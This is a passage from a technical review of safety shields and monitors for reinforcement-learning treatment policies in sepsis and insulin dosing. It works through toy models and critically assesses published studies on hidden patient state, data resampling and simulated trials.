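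The sepsis records show how wide these ranges can be. A model with 1,000 patient states, 25 dose combinations and ten possible next states for each pair of state and dose would have 250,000 transitions. The 19,418 MIMIC-III patients contribute at most 18 decisions each, or an average of at most 14 per pair. With 95% confidence for the whole model, the margin on each transition probability would be about ±76 percentage points at that average. The worst-case risk of harm would then look very high for almost every action.

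Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods can give narrower ranges. If a total risk limit of 5% is divided evenly among 18 decisions, each may carry a risk of 0.28%. But even with an exact calculation, showing that an action's risk is below 0.28% would take about 5,600 uses in the same state without any harm. Using fewer states would help, but it would treat different patients as if they were alike.

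The learning method protects against sparse data by copying the recorded policy wherever an action has too few observations. This limits how much worse the new policy can be than the recorded one, but it doesn't provide safety if the recorded policy was itself unsafe. On four benchmark problems, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases. It also improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data, probably because it removed actions that had looked good only by chance.

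Brorholt and colleagues start from the same assumption about which next states are possible, but they collect data while the policy learns by trial and error. As the ranges narrow, the program recomputes the shield, which can then allow more actions. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, and if no other evidence about it arrives, the range never narrows and the block is permanent. An optimistic version uses the 10% figure, allows the action and learns from the result. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but with patients it would mean trying a treatment because the data haven't yet shown it to be too dangerous. Here too the threshold is local, and a policy can reach a state in which no action meets it.

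*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the risk over the whole course of treatment. The monitor state includes a violation budget, which is the probability of harm still allowed from now on. Before each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts this choice if the average of the new budgets does not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the range.

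Suppose the present budget is 5%, and the next state is "unstable" with probability 10% and "stable" otherwise. The policy could assign a budget of 32% to unstable and 2% to stable, because 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5. If the probability of becoming unstable is known only to lie between 5% and 15%, the worst-case average is 0.15 × 32 + 0.85 × 2 = 6.5, so the shield rejects the assignment. The policy then has to lower the unstable budget to 22%, which is 10 points less than it could assign if the probability were known to be exactly 10%.

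Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every policy their shield accepts is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and that the shield can accept every policy with this property. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the budgets supply the missing information. In the two-branch example, the policy must divide the 50% between complications A and B before either occurs. It can assign 100% to A and 0% to B, or the reverse, but not 100% to both.

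In experiments, the shields kept the risk below the limit in unknown MDPs, and the policies earned more reward as the number of samples grew. Shields based on single estimates sometimes let the risk exceed the limit. But a policy learned from hospital records outputs only doses, so to use this shield, engineers would have to retrain the policy to assign budgets as well, or write a rule that assigns them.

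The risk limit also leaves out the chance that the ranges are wrong. With 95% confidence in the ranges and a 5% limit on harm, the overall probability of harm could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%, because harm could be certain when the ranges are wrong. The confidence level covers only sampling error. It assumes that future patients follow the same MDP as the recorded ones, and no number of records from one hospital can show that this holds at another.

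## Hidden patient state and harm between decisions

A proof about a shield applies to the state the shield receives, which may differ from the patient's true state. Insulin sensitivity changes with illness and exercise, absorption varies with the injection site, and a blood test may reveal failing kidneys only after several doses. The record may also omit a dose.

In the toy insulin model, one unrecorded dose can lead the shield to allow an unsafe one. Here g is glucose in units of 10 mg/dL, b is the drop still to come from the previous dose, and the shield allows a dose u if 2u ≤ g − b − 7. If glucose is 90 mg/dL and the record shows no active insulin, the shield allows 1 unit. But if the patient injected an unrecorded unit one step earlier, b is really 1, and without food glucose falls to 70 and then to 60. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee doesn't cover this patient because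 the shield used b = 0.

### Tracking every possible state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the policy receives observations instead of the state itself. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built a shield for POMDPs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their monitor tracks the set of all states compatible with the actions and observations so far. After each action, it lists every state that could follow, then deletes those that contradict the new observation.

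In the toy model, suppose glucose was 90 at the last step, no insulin was active and the shield gave none. The patient may have injected one unit, eaten, done both or neither. A new reading of 80 means insulin without food, and 100 means food without insulin. A reading of 90 fits both "neither" and "both", so the monitor has to keep both b = 0 and b = 1 as possibilities. If b = 1, no further insulin is safe, so the shield blocks a unit that it would have allowed based on the record alone.

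A set of possible states can have no safe action even when each state in it is safe by itself. If glucose above 90 also counts as harm, a patient with g = 9 and b = 0 needs exactly 1 unit in case of food, while a patient with g = 9 and b = 1 must have none, so no dose is safe for both. Carr and colleagues therefore solve the problem for sets. A set is winning if a single way of choosing actions, based only on observations, avoids harm from every state in it. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow is also winning.

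The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of hidden states. Five levels of insulin sensitivity and four absorption speeds give 20 hidden states, which can form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets. If glucose and the dose counters add 1,000 visible combinations, there may be about a billion cases to analyze in advance, although many may never arise. A running monitor needs only 20 bits to store the current set, one for each hidden state.

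Carr and colleagues rely on a theorem that whether a set of possible states is winning doesn't depend on how probable each state is, so the designer needs to list the possible transitions but not their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids harm, a conservative list is enough, meaning one that includes every transition that could happen, even if it also includes some that couldn't. It must therefore include the effects of unrecorded insulin.

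The experiments used six grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze from an uncertain starting position. Without a shield, one learning algorithm broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. With the shield, it never broke the rule, as expected from the theorem when the simulator matches the model. Switching the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, so training with a shield had not made the policy safe without one.

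In one task the program could scan the grid instead of moving, which reduced the set of possible positions. In treatment, a finger-prick test or a question to the patient could similarly reduce the set of possible patient states. The shield should be able to choose these actions, because one of them may be the only way to make a useful dose permissible again.

### Using probabilities to narrow the possibilities

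A set gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. Suppose 5% of patients in the toy example have injected an unrecorded unit, and 20% eat in any step whether or not they have injected. The reading stays at 90 if neither event occurs, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, or if both occur, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Given a steady reading, the probability of hidden insulin is 0.01/0.77, or 1.3%. A shield that requires 95% confidence would allow the unit that the set-based shield blocks.

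The result depends on the estimates. People often inject because they are about to eat. If 90% of those who inject also eat, the probability of hidden insulin rises to 5.6% (0.045/0.805), and the same shield blocks the unit of insulin.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) deal with this by calculating a range for each observation probability from labelled data. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over hidden states that the ranges permit, or a slightly larger set that is easier to compute. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every distribution it tracks.

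They compared shields in four simulated tasks, including an aircraft following a runway by camera and a robot that has to distinguish 50 states with only three possible observations. A run was "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. With each probabilistic shield set for the fewest failures, two of the tasks gave these results:

| Shield | Aircraft: failed / stuck | Obstacle grid: failed / stuck |
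|---|---|---|
| Single estimate of each probability | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| Range for each probability | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
| Set of possible states, no probabilities | Blocks almost every run at the start | About 1–2% / 98–99% |

Using ranges reduced failures but left more runs stuck. In a third task, balancing a pole, the observations nearly identified the state, and the shields that could run worked about equally well. The shield with ranges was too slow for that task and for the fourth, which had 344 states.

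The guarantee is weak over a long course of treatment. If γ is the probability that an action suited to the true state keeps the system safe for one more step, the proof shows that the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 95% and γ = 1, this bound is about 40% over the 18 decisions of the sepsis problem. The proof also requires the true observation probabilities to lie within the ranges and the system's dynamics to be known exactly, but for patients the dynamics are uncertain too.

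### An estimate with a margin for error

A cheaper method keeps one estimate of the hidden state and adds a margin. If b̂ is the estimated active insulin and the error is at most e, the rule in the toy model becomes

2u ≤ g − b̂ − e − 7.

At g = 10 with b̂ = 0 and e = 1, the shield allows 1 unit, which is safe if the patient has taken at most one unrecorded unit. If the patient has taken two unrecorded units, glucose falls to 70 and then to 60. A margin of 2 would have prevented this by blocking the dose, but it would also block the dose for every patient whose record is correct. The Glycemic Safety Tube depends on similar error bounds for its estimates of insulin and insulin's effect.

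*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the margin from past prediction errors. The bound on each prediction is probabilistic, and the theorem limits the average rate of unsafe events. If a margin covered 95% of errors in glucose forecasts made every five minutes, about 14 of a day's 288 forecasts would still be off by more than the margin.

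Those failures may also occur together. A margin based on ordinary days is a poor guide to the hour after a double injection, and it can widen only after the errors have appeared. Scarbro and Mangal note that the usual conformal guarantee assumes new cases resemble the calibration data, and that a new policy can violate this assumption by taking the system into different states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also uses a probabilistic safety criterion. Its shield accepts states from which a backup controller can recover with high probability, because checking every combination of disturbance and measurement noise is difficult.

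### When the dose record is wrong

Software bugs, like missing injections, can create false dose records. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) examines a bug in Trio, an insulin-delivery program, that drops records of temporary changes to the pump's background rate. The program then logs the scheduled rate as if the pump had delivered it, so the record includes insulin that the patient never received.

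Overestimating active insulin makes corrections smaller, but this error can also lead to extra insulin because the program uses the same log to estimate insulin sensitivity. In a 24-hour simulation, the false record led the faulty program to estimate a lower sensitivity than a corrected version did, and it eventually gave an extra 0.5 units. A designer therefore has to check how such an error affects every estimate that uses the record, since it can make one calculation more cautious and another dangerous.

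A pump can also deliver insulin that the body never absorbs. In one simulated case in *DiabAgent* (2026), a leak at the infusion site reduced effective delivery to 15%. An AI agent controlling the insulin attributed the weak response to unreported food or changed insulin needs, and replaced the infusion set about 12.75 hours after the leak began. The leak returned twice, but the agent didn't replace the set again. A minimum-interval rule rejected one of the 60 boluses the agent requested. The rule worked correctly, but it could not detect that the body wasn't absorbing most of the insulin.

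Raising the dose in such a case is risky because the leak may stop. If someone replaces the infusion set, a dose that was barely sufficient at 15% delivery would deliver more than six times as much drug. A shield that includes delivery among its hidden states would have to treat both "leaking" and "working" as possible until a test or a new infusion set resolved the uncertainty.

### Detecting unannounced events

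In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) look for cases in which people use an automated system in ways its designers did not intend. In their example, a person with type 1 diabetes fails to announce a meal to an insulin controller, so no bolus accompanies it. They convert glucose and insulin readings into an image and train a neural network to distinguish the period around a snack from a later period without one.

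The data came from an earlier trial. Of the 12 people who completed it, five had enough recorded snacks, between 7 and 18 each. A separate model for each of these five classified 60–69% of the test images correctly. Guessing would get 50% right, because the two classes were the same size. The five people had only 55 snacks in total, and each snack supplied nearly 30 images. If images of the same snack were in both the training and the test data, even these results are too favourable.

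This accuracy is too low for a shield to rely on. Suppose one period in ten contains an unannounced snack and the detector is right 65% of the time, whether or not there was a snack. Per 100 periods, it raises 6.5 correct alarms and 31.5 false ones, so only 17% of alarms are correct. A snack alarm is a reason to give more insulin, so acting on a false one could cause hypoglycaemia. The study did not test detection of unrecorded insulin doses, for which a missed alarm would be more dangerous.

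*A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* (Beneyto, Puig and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that comes closer to tracking a set of states. It runs several patient models in parallel, for situations such as fasting, digesting a meal and altered insulin sensitivity. Each model predicts a range for the next glucose reading, and a reading outside that range counts as evidence against the model. An automaton combines this evidence with the patient's announcements to identify unannounced or misestimated meals and rescue carbohydrates that the patient did not eat.

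To detect an unannounced meal during fasting, the monitor waits until glucose is above 160 mg/dL and has been rising for 30 minutes. This prevents some false alarms but delays detection. If the evidence matches none of the listed changes, the automaton stays in its present state. A shield should instead become more cautious, because an unexplained reading may mean the true situation is missing from the list. For example, an unrecorded injection could look much like exercise, since both make glucose fall faster than expected.

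### Harm between checks

Even a correct state estimate goes out of date. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL at 8:00, falls to 50 at 10:00 and recovers to 130 by noon after the patient drinks juice. A monitor that reads glucose every four hours, at 8:00 and noon, reports no breach because it misses the low at 10:00.

The gap between decisions also changes which actions are safe. In the toy model, a dose of 1 unit is safe at g = 9 and b = 0 because the shield can withhold insulin at the next step. If the dose is instead an infusion of 1 unit per step and the nurse returns only after two steps, glucose falls to 80 and then to 60. If decisions are more frequent in the model than the ward can provide, the calculated safe region will be too large.

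### A simulated trial of resampled records

Hospital staff make decisions at irregular times, but researchers often sort the records into equal time intervals, or bins, before training a policy. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 medical studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data in time.

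Grouping readings into time bins can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's glucose falls to 60 mg/dL at 9:10 and a nurse stops the insulin at 9:18. A common method pairs each action with the average reading from the previous bin, so that the policy doesn't learn from readings taken after the action. With one-hour bins, the nurse appears to stop insulin in response to the 8:00–9:00 readings, and the low glucose appears to follow. A patient model fitted to such data could wrongly predict that stopping insulin causes low glucose, and a shield built on that model might block the action the patient needs.

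Frost and colleagues measured how often binning reverses the apparent order of glucose readings and the insulin changes that follow them, using 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who received insulin infusions. They identified 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Binning reversed the apparent order in over 70% of these pairs, and wider bins reversed more. Such short delays make this likely, because two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin. Averaging also hid many high and low readings.

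The same study tested the effect on learned policies in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. It used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. Decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. A moderately good policy acted as the clinician and produced 10 million recorded steps. Frost and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, 50 times each, on the original data and on versions with 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour intervals.

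Policies trained on the original timings performed best with both algorithms that try to improve on the recorded treatment. Resampling lowered performance by up to 60%. Every algorithm trained on four-hour bins, the standard interval in the sepsis studies, did worse than the simulated clinician. Evaluation on the binned records hid the problem by predicting returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

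The 10-minute version caused a different problem. It split a two-hour infusion into 12 separate decisions, so a policy could learn to expect frequent chances to correct a mistake. Evaluations using this version were fairly accurate, but policies trained on it still performed worse than those trained on the original data.

The simulated decision times were random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them, so the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain. The trial also did not include a shield, but its results are still a good reason to keep the original times in any data used to build one. A semi-Markov decision process keeps them by modelling the next state and the time until the next decision together.

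### Choosing when to check again

In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose, at each clinical interaction, a dosing rule and how long to follow it before the next interaction. That time must fall between a minimum and a maximum, and the policy may use at most K interactions over the whole course of treatment. The aim is to keep the probability of any breach, including one between interactions, below a limit α.

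Let g(x) be a safety function that is zero or negative when the patient state x is safe. (This is a different g from the glucose variable in the toy model.) At interaction k, the method requires g to stay at or below zero even after adding the largest change expected before the next interaction, which lasts δ:

g(xₖ) + L [ b(e^(|λ|δ) − 1)/|λ| + c e^(|λ|δ) W ] ≤ 0.

L bounds how fast g can change with the patient state, b is the drift at the start of the interval, λ describes how fast deviations grow, W bounds the total disturbance, and c measures the patient's sensitivity to it. When λ is zero, the first term in the brackets is bδ.

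Suppose lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, must stay below 8.5 mmol/L. It drifts upward by at most 0.5 per hour, disturbances add at most 0.25 per hour, and λ is zero. A patient can wait four hours only if lactate is now at most 8.5 − 4 × 0.75 = 5.5. Sicker patients get shorter intervals, so a patient at 7 needs another check within two hours.

The bound can also become too large to be useful. If λ is 0.5 per hour and everything else stays the same, the margin is about 1.1 mmol/L for one hour but 13.8 mmol/L for four hours, which is more than the limit. The formula uses the absolute value of λ, so the calculated deviations grow even for a patient whose condition tends to settle.

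Wang and colleagues prove that the whole course meets the limit α if each check fails with probability at most ε = α/(2K). The factor of two allows for both a failed check and an unusually large disturbance. With α = 5% and K = 8, ε is about 0.3%. If only the average disturbance is known, W has to be 320 times that average. If the disturbance behaves roughly like a normal distribution, the average plus 3.4 standard deviations is enough. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends mostly on which assumptions about disturbances can be justified.

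The practical version estimates the margin from recorded patients by comparing their states at the start and end of each interval. This can miss the harm the method is meant to prevent. For the patient whose glucose went from 120 to 50 and back to 130, the recorded change would be only 10. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues simplified further by using a constant margin, because one that varied with the state and interval made learning unstable.

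They tested the method in a simulator fitted to one representative sepsis patient from MIMIC-III, with eight interactions and 500 simulated courses per method. With constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Measure | Policy chooses the intervals | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Courses counted as safe | 100% | 0.6% |
| Mean lactate (mmol/L) | 6.23 | 8.53 |
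| Mean SOFA score (higher means worse organ failure) | 7.85 | 8.15 |

A second constrained algorithm was safe in 99.6% of courses with flexible intervals and 4.6% with equal ones. Flexible intervals alone were not enough, since two algorithms that used them without safety constraints were safe in only 25.8% and 3.2% of courses.

These results provide little evidence about brief harm between checks. With equal intervals, mean lactate was already above the limit, so those policies were failing at ordinary lactate control. The safety measure also covers only the period after a critical time (20 hours in the plots), while the theorem covers the course from the beginning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 8.5 is permissive, because doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and associate levels above 4 with significantly higher mortality. They also call the differences in SOFA score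 modest.

The method assumes that the full patient state is known at every interaction, and its general form lets the dosing rule respond continuously to that state between interactions. An unrecorded dose would therefore undermine this guarantee as well. To account for hidden state, the margin would have to include the estimation error at the start of the interval and the growth of that error until the next check. Patients with uncertain records would then need earlier checks, even when their latest readings look normal.

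## Tests on simulated patients

The guarantees so far depend on assumptions about the patient. Researchers can use a simulator, a set of equations for how a virtual patient responds to food and drugs, to break those assumptions without hurting anyone. They can repeat the same overdose a thousand times. They can also simulate the same patient with and without a shield, keeping the meals and random events identical, so that any difference in outcome comes from the shield. A hospital cannot make this comparison, because a real patient goes through each course of treatment only once.

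A simulator contains only the events its designers put into it. If they leave out leaking infusion sites or unrecorded injections, the tests can't reveal shield failures that these would cause. The shield's own patient model may also use the same equations as the simulator, in which case the test can't show whether those equations describe real patients correctly. More runs reduce the random error in a simulated failure rate, but they don't correct for differences between virtual and real patients.

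### Switching to zero insulin

An early test used Simplex, an engineering design that pairs a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) used a neural-network policy as the unverified controller. One of their test cases was a simulated artificial pancreas, in which a program links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump.

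The simple controller gives no insulin, which is the most a pump can do to prevent low glucose. A state is recoverable if glucose would stay at or above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) after the insulin stops. Before each dose, the decision module simulates the next time step and switches to zero insulin if the resulting state would be unrecoverable. In the toy insulin model, a dose of 2 at g = 10 and b = 1 would trigger the switch because it would make low glucose unavoidable.

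This is blunter than the shield for the toy model, which would have allowed a dose of 1. The switch also lasts longer, because the policy regains control only when a simulation shows that it would go ten time steps without triggering another switch. This prevents rapid switching, but the patient may miss some insulin that would have been safe.

While the simple controller is in charge, the program retrains the policy by simulating the doses the policy would have given and penalising those that lead to an unrecoverable state. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained policy. Of the first 400 simulated courses, 250 triggered a switch to the simple controller, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. When run without the safety system from 1,000 random starting states, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state every time, while the retrained policy never did.

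Penalising bad proposals seems important. In a separate test with a simulated pendulum, policies that learned only from safe replacement actions proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while policies penalised for such proposals made none. This fits the result of Carr and colleagues, whose policy often broke the safety rule once its shield was removed.

The insulin test provides little evidence about what happens when the patient model is wrong. Phan and colleagues justify the poorly trained policy by noting that a real policy may have learned from a patient with different parameters. But in their test only the policy was faulty. The decision module had the full patient state and the right equations, so it could detect every unrecoverable dose. If a real patient were more sensitive to insulin than the model assumed, the module could switch too late.

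### Rules tuned to each patient

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested a safety monitor by making the insulin controller malfunction. They ran OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, on ten virtual patients and a second controller on ten others. They injected software faults, such as a glucose value stuck at its maximum, and simulated 882 faulty runs of about 12 hours for each patient.

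The monitor checks each command to the pump against 12 rules written in signal temporal logic. The rules are "context-aware", meaning the same command may be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. For example, the controller must not increase insulin when glucose is below its target and falling while insulin on board is above a threshold and rising. General medical knowledge is enough to write the form of these rules, but the thresholds differ between patients, so the program learned them from faulty runs that ended in a hazard. Zhou and colleagues define a hazard as a period when a standard index of glucose risk is high and still rising.

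For three patients, Zhou and colleagues compared individual thresholds with thresholds learned from other patients. The individual thresholds missed at most 2% of hazardous samples, while those learned from other patients missed 21–28%.

Without a monitor, about a third of the faulty OpenAPS runs led to a hazard, on average about three hours after the fault began. The monitor's warning came about two hours before the hazard. It stopped the insulin when it predicted low glucose and gave the maximum dose when it predicted high glucose. These responses prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree, a standard machine-learning method, prevented 40% and caused 227 new ones, because it raised many more false alarms.

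The monitor missed at most about 2% of hazardous samples, so detection was not the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pump limited the success rate because it can't remove insulin or supply sugar.

Another monitor, which used a patient model to forecast glucose, prevented only 4% of the hazards. But it forecast just one five-minute step ahead, and its warnings came at least 1.6 hours later than those of the context-aware rules. This is a good argument against very short forecasts, but longer ones may still be useful.

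The runs included no meals or exercise, and the study assumed that the monitor received correct sensor data. A sensor fault could mislead both the controller and the monitor. Individual thresholds would also be hard to obtain for real patients, because the study derived them from many dangerous runs of each simulated patient. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulations or several days of a patient's own data. But when they learned the thresholds from fault-free simulated data, the monitor gave no warning in 9% of hazardous runs.

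### Training on one patient, testing on nine others

Both of these safety systems had a model or thresholds that matched the patient. Kwon and colleagues tested policies and shields on unfamiliar patients. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 with or without one. (People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it weakly.) Each of the three settings has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

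Kwon and colleagues used eight constrained learning algorithms, which differ mainly in how they keep the average cost below its limit. For each algorithm, setting and age group, they trained a policy on patient 1 in one-day episodes. They then tested each policy for seven simulated days on patients 2 to 10 and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

With constrained policy optimization (CPO), average time in range was 87.28% on the training patients and 76.73% on the unseen ones. For six of the other algorithms, it was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the unseen patients. The last algorithm, PCPO, was below 40% on both groups, so its problem was poor training.

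Training on one patient is a harsh test, and a policy that had learned from many patients might lose less performance. On the other hand, performance fell even though the simulator gave the "unshielded" policies a basic safety gate. The simulator rejected any bolus when glucose was below 70 mg/dL or when the previous bolus was less than an hour old, and it allowed at most eight boluses a day.

### How the forecasting shield works

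The shield forecasts glucose for the next two hours, in 24 steps of five minutes. Its forecasting model has to adapt to a new patient without retraining. It contains several neural networks, each of which helps to turn the patient's recent glucose, insulin and food into a possible future glucose curve. The program combines these curves using the weights w that best fit the patient's own earlier readings:

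w* = argmin ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

Here y lists the patient's actual glucose changes, G lists the changes each curve predicted for the same periods, and λ penalizes large weights. Suppose one curve represents a strong response to insulin and another a weak one. If the patient's glucose fell by an amount about halfway between the two predictions, the program gives both curves similar weights in the next forecast.

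At each decision, the shield does the following:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it favours a snack with about 15 g of carbohydrate and penalises every insulin dose.
2. If glucose is at least 60 but below 80, it skips the forecast.
3. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates as most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
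4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the hypoglycaemia limit of 70. The rescue rule in step 1 does not use the forecast, so it works even when the forecasting model is wrong. When glucose is between 70 and 180, another rule penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels to discourage aggressive corrections.

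### Gains in time in range

The table shows how the shield changed the results on unseen patients. Each cell gives the change in time in range, followed by the change in glucose variability, both in percentage points. Variability here is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, so a decrease is an improvement.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
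| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |

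The largest gain was for PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump. This algorithm adjusts the penalty on costs during training, and the shield raised its time in range by 14.15 points, to 92.95%. CPO reached 95.05% in the same setting. In type 1 diabetes, the average gain over all eight algorithms was 4.5 points. (Kwon and colleagues report 6.08, which is close to the average for the six that improved.)

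Some of these averages are unstable because they come from only three seeds. RCPO's shielded result in type 2 diabetes with a pump was 84.28%, with a standard deviation of more than 10 points. CRPO's large gain without a pump has a reported standard deviation of exactly zero, so it may come from a single run.

Without a pump, glucose variability rose by 4 to 6 points with the shield for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues think the rescue snacks probably caused this, because snacks raise glucose abruptly. These algorithms also had more high-glucose events with the shield, which fits this explanation. A snack may be the right response to an approaching low, but frequent snacks mean the shield is adjusting insulin too late.

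For every algorithm except PCPO, the shield intervened in 28–34% of decisions, so the policy and the shield together determined much of the treatment. Forecasting also made the simulations 30 to 40 times slower, but this matters less in a real system that decides only once every five minutes.

The main tests assumed that patients accepted every recommendation that passed the simulator's checks. In a further test, they accepted only half. The shield still helped, but the gain for CRPO, averaged over the three diabetes settings, fell from 9.2 to 2.9 points. These figures may be slightly overstated, because Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for each case and reported the one with the highest time in range.

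### Forecasts compared with fixed rules

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it forces a snack and blocks insulin. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses. If glucose is above 250 and there are fewer than 2 units of insulin on board, it forces a correction. In type 1 diabetes, two of the algorithms gave these results:

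| Policy and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

(These averages come from a separate set of tables and differ slightly from the earlier ones. The event rates and time in range do not add up to 100%, so the low-glucose figures are not directly comparable with the American Diabetes Association's goal for time below 70.)

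Eight algorithms and three diabetes settings give 24 comparisons between the two shields. Forecasting gave a higher time in range in 23 of them, but fixed rules gave fewer low-glucose events in 21. Kwon and colleagues conclude that forecasting is usually better because it also scores better on an index that combines the risks of high and low glucose. That conclusion is reasonable for overall glucose control, but if the shield's job is to prevent hypoglycaemia, the more immediate danger, the same results favour fixed rules.

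Fixed rules gave a higher time in range than the forecasting shield only for PCPO without a pump, at 47.3% against 45.4%. The forecasting shield mostly adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already favours, so it can do little to improve a very poor policy, while fixed rules can override the policy completely.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, because the two shields also differ in other ways. The fixed rules force a snack at 70 mg/dL instead of 60, and they force insulin above 250. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which forced insulin causes low glucose, which triggers a snack, which causes high glucose again. They did not test a simpler set of rules that only blocked insulin, which might avoid much of this cycle.

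### What the theorem covers

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of hypoglycaemia. Let Ĝ_τ(a) be the forecast glucose at time τ after action a, and G_τ(a) the actual glucose. They call the forecasting model (ε, α)-reliable if, for any action a,

P( max_τ [Ĝ_τ(a) − G_τ(a)] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the maximum is over the forecast period. In words, the probability that the forecast is ever too high by more than ε is at most α. If the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, the theorem says that any action it permits keeps glucose at or above 70 throughout the period with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is short. With ε = 10, the shield permits an action only if the forecast never falls below 80, and a forecast that is at most 10 too high then means that actual glucose never falls below 70.

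This covers only one two-hour forecast period. Rapid-acting insulin lasts about five hours, so a dose could pass the check and cause low blood sugar in the third hour. The policy also makes a new decision every five minutes, so small risks add up.

Choosing among several forecasts also raises the chance that the shield permits a dangerous dose. Suppose five doses would each cause a low, and the model has an independent 5% chance of overestimating glucose by more than ε for each one. The shield permits a dangerous dose only when the model makes such an error, so the probability that it permits at least one is up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In practice, forecasts for the same patient tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the figure would probably be lower.

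If the model is reliable for each patient history separately, choosing among its forecasts does not make the chosen one less reliable. The history determines the forecasts, so comparing them gives no new information about their errors. But data on past errors can usually show only that a model is reliable on average over many histories. The shield then needs joint coverage, meaning that the errors for all the candidate actions stay within ε at once with probability at least 1 − α. With five candidates, if each error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding ε, the union bound keeps the chance that any of them does at or below 5%.

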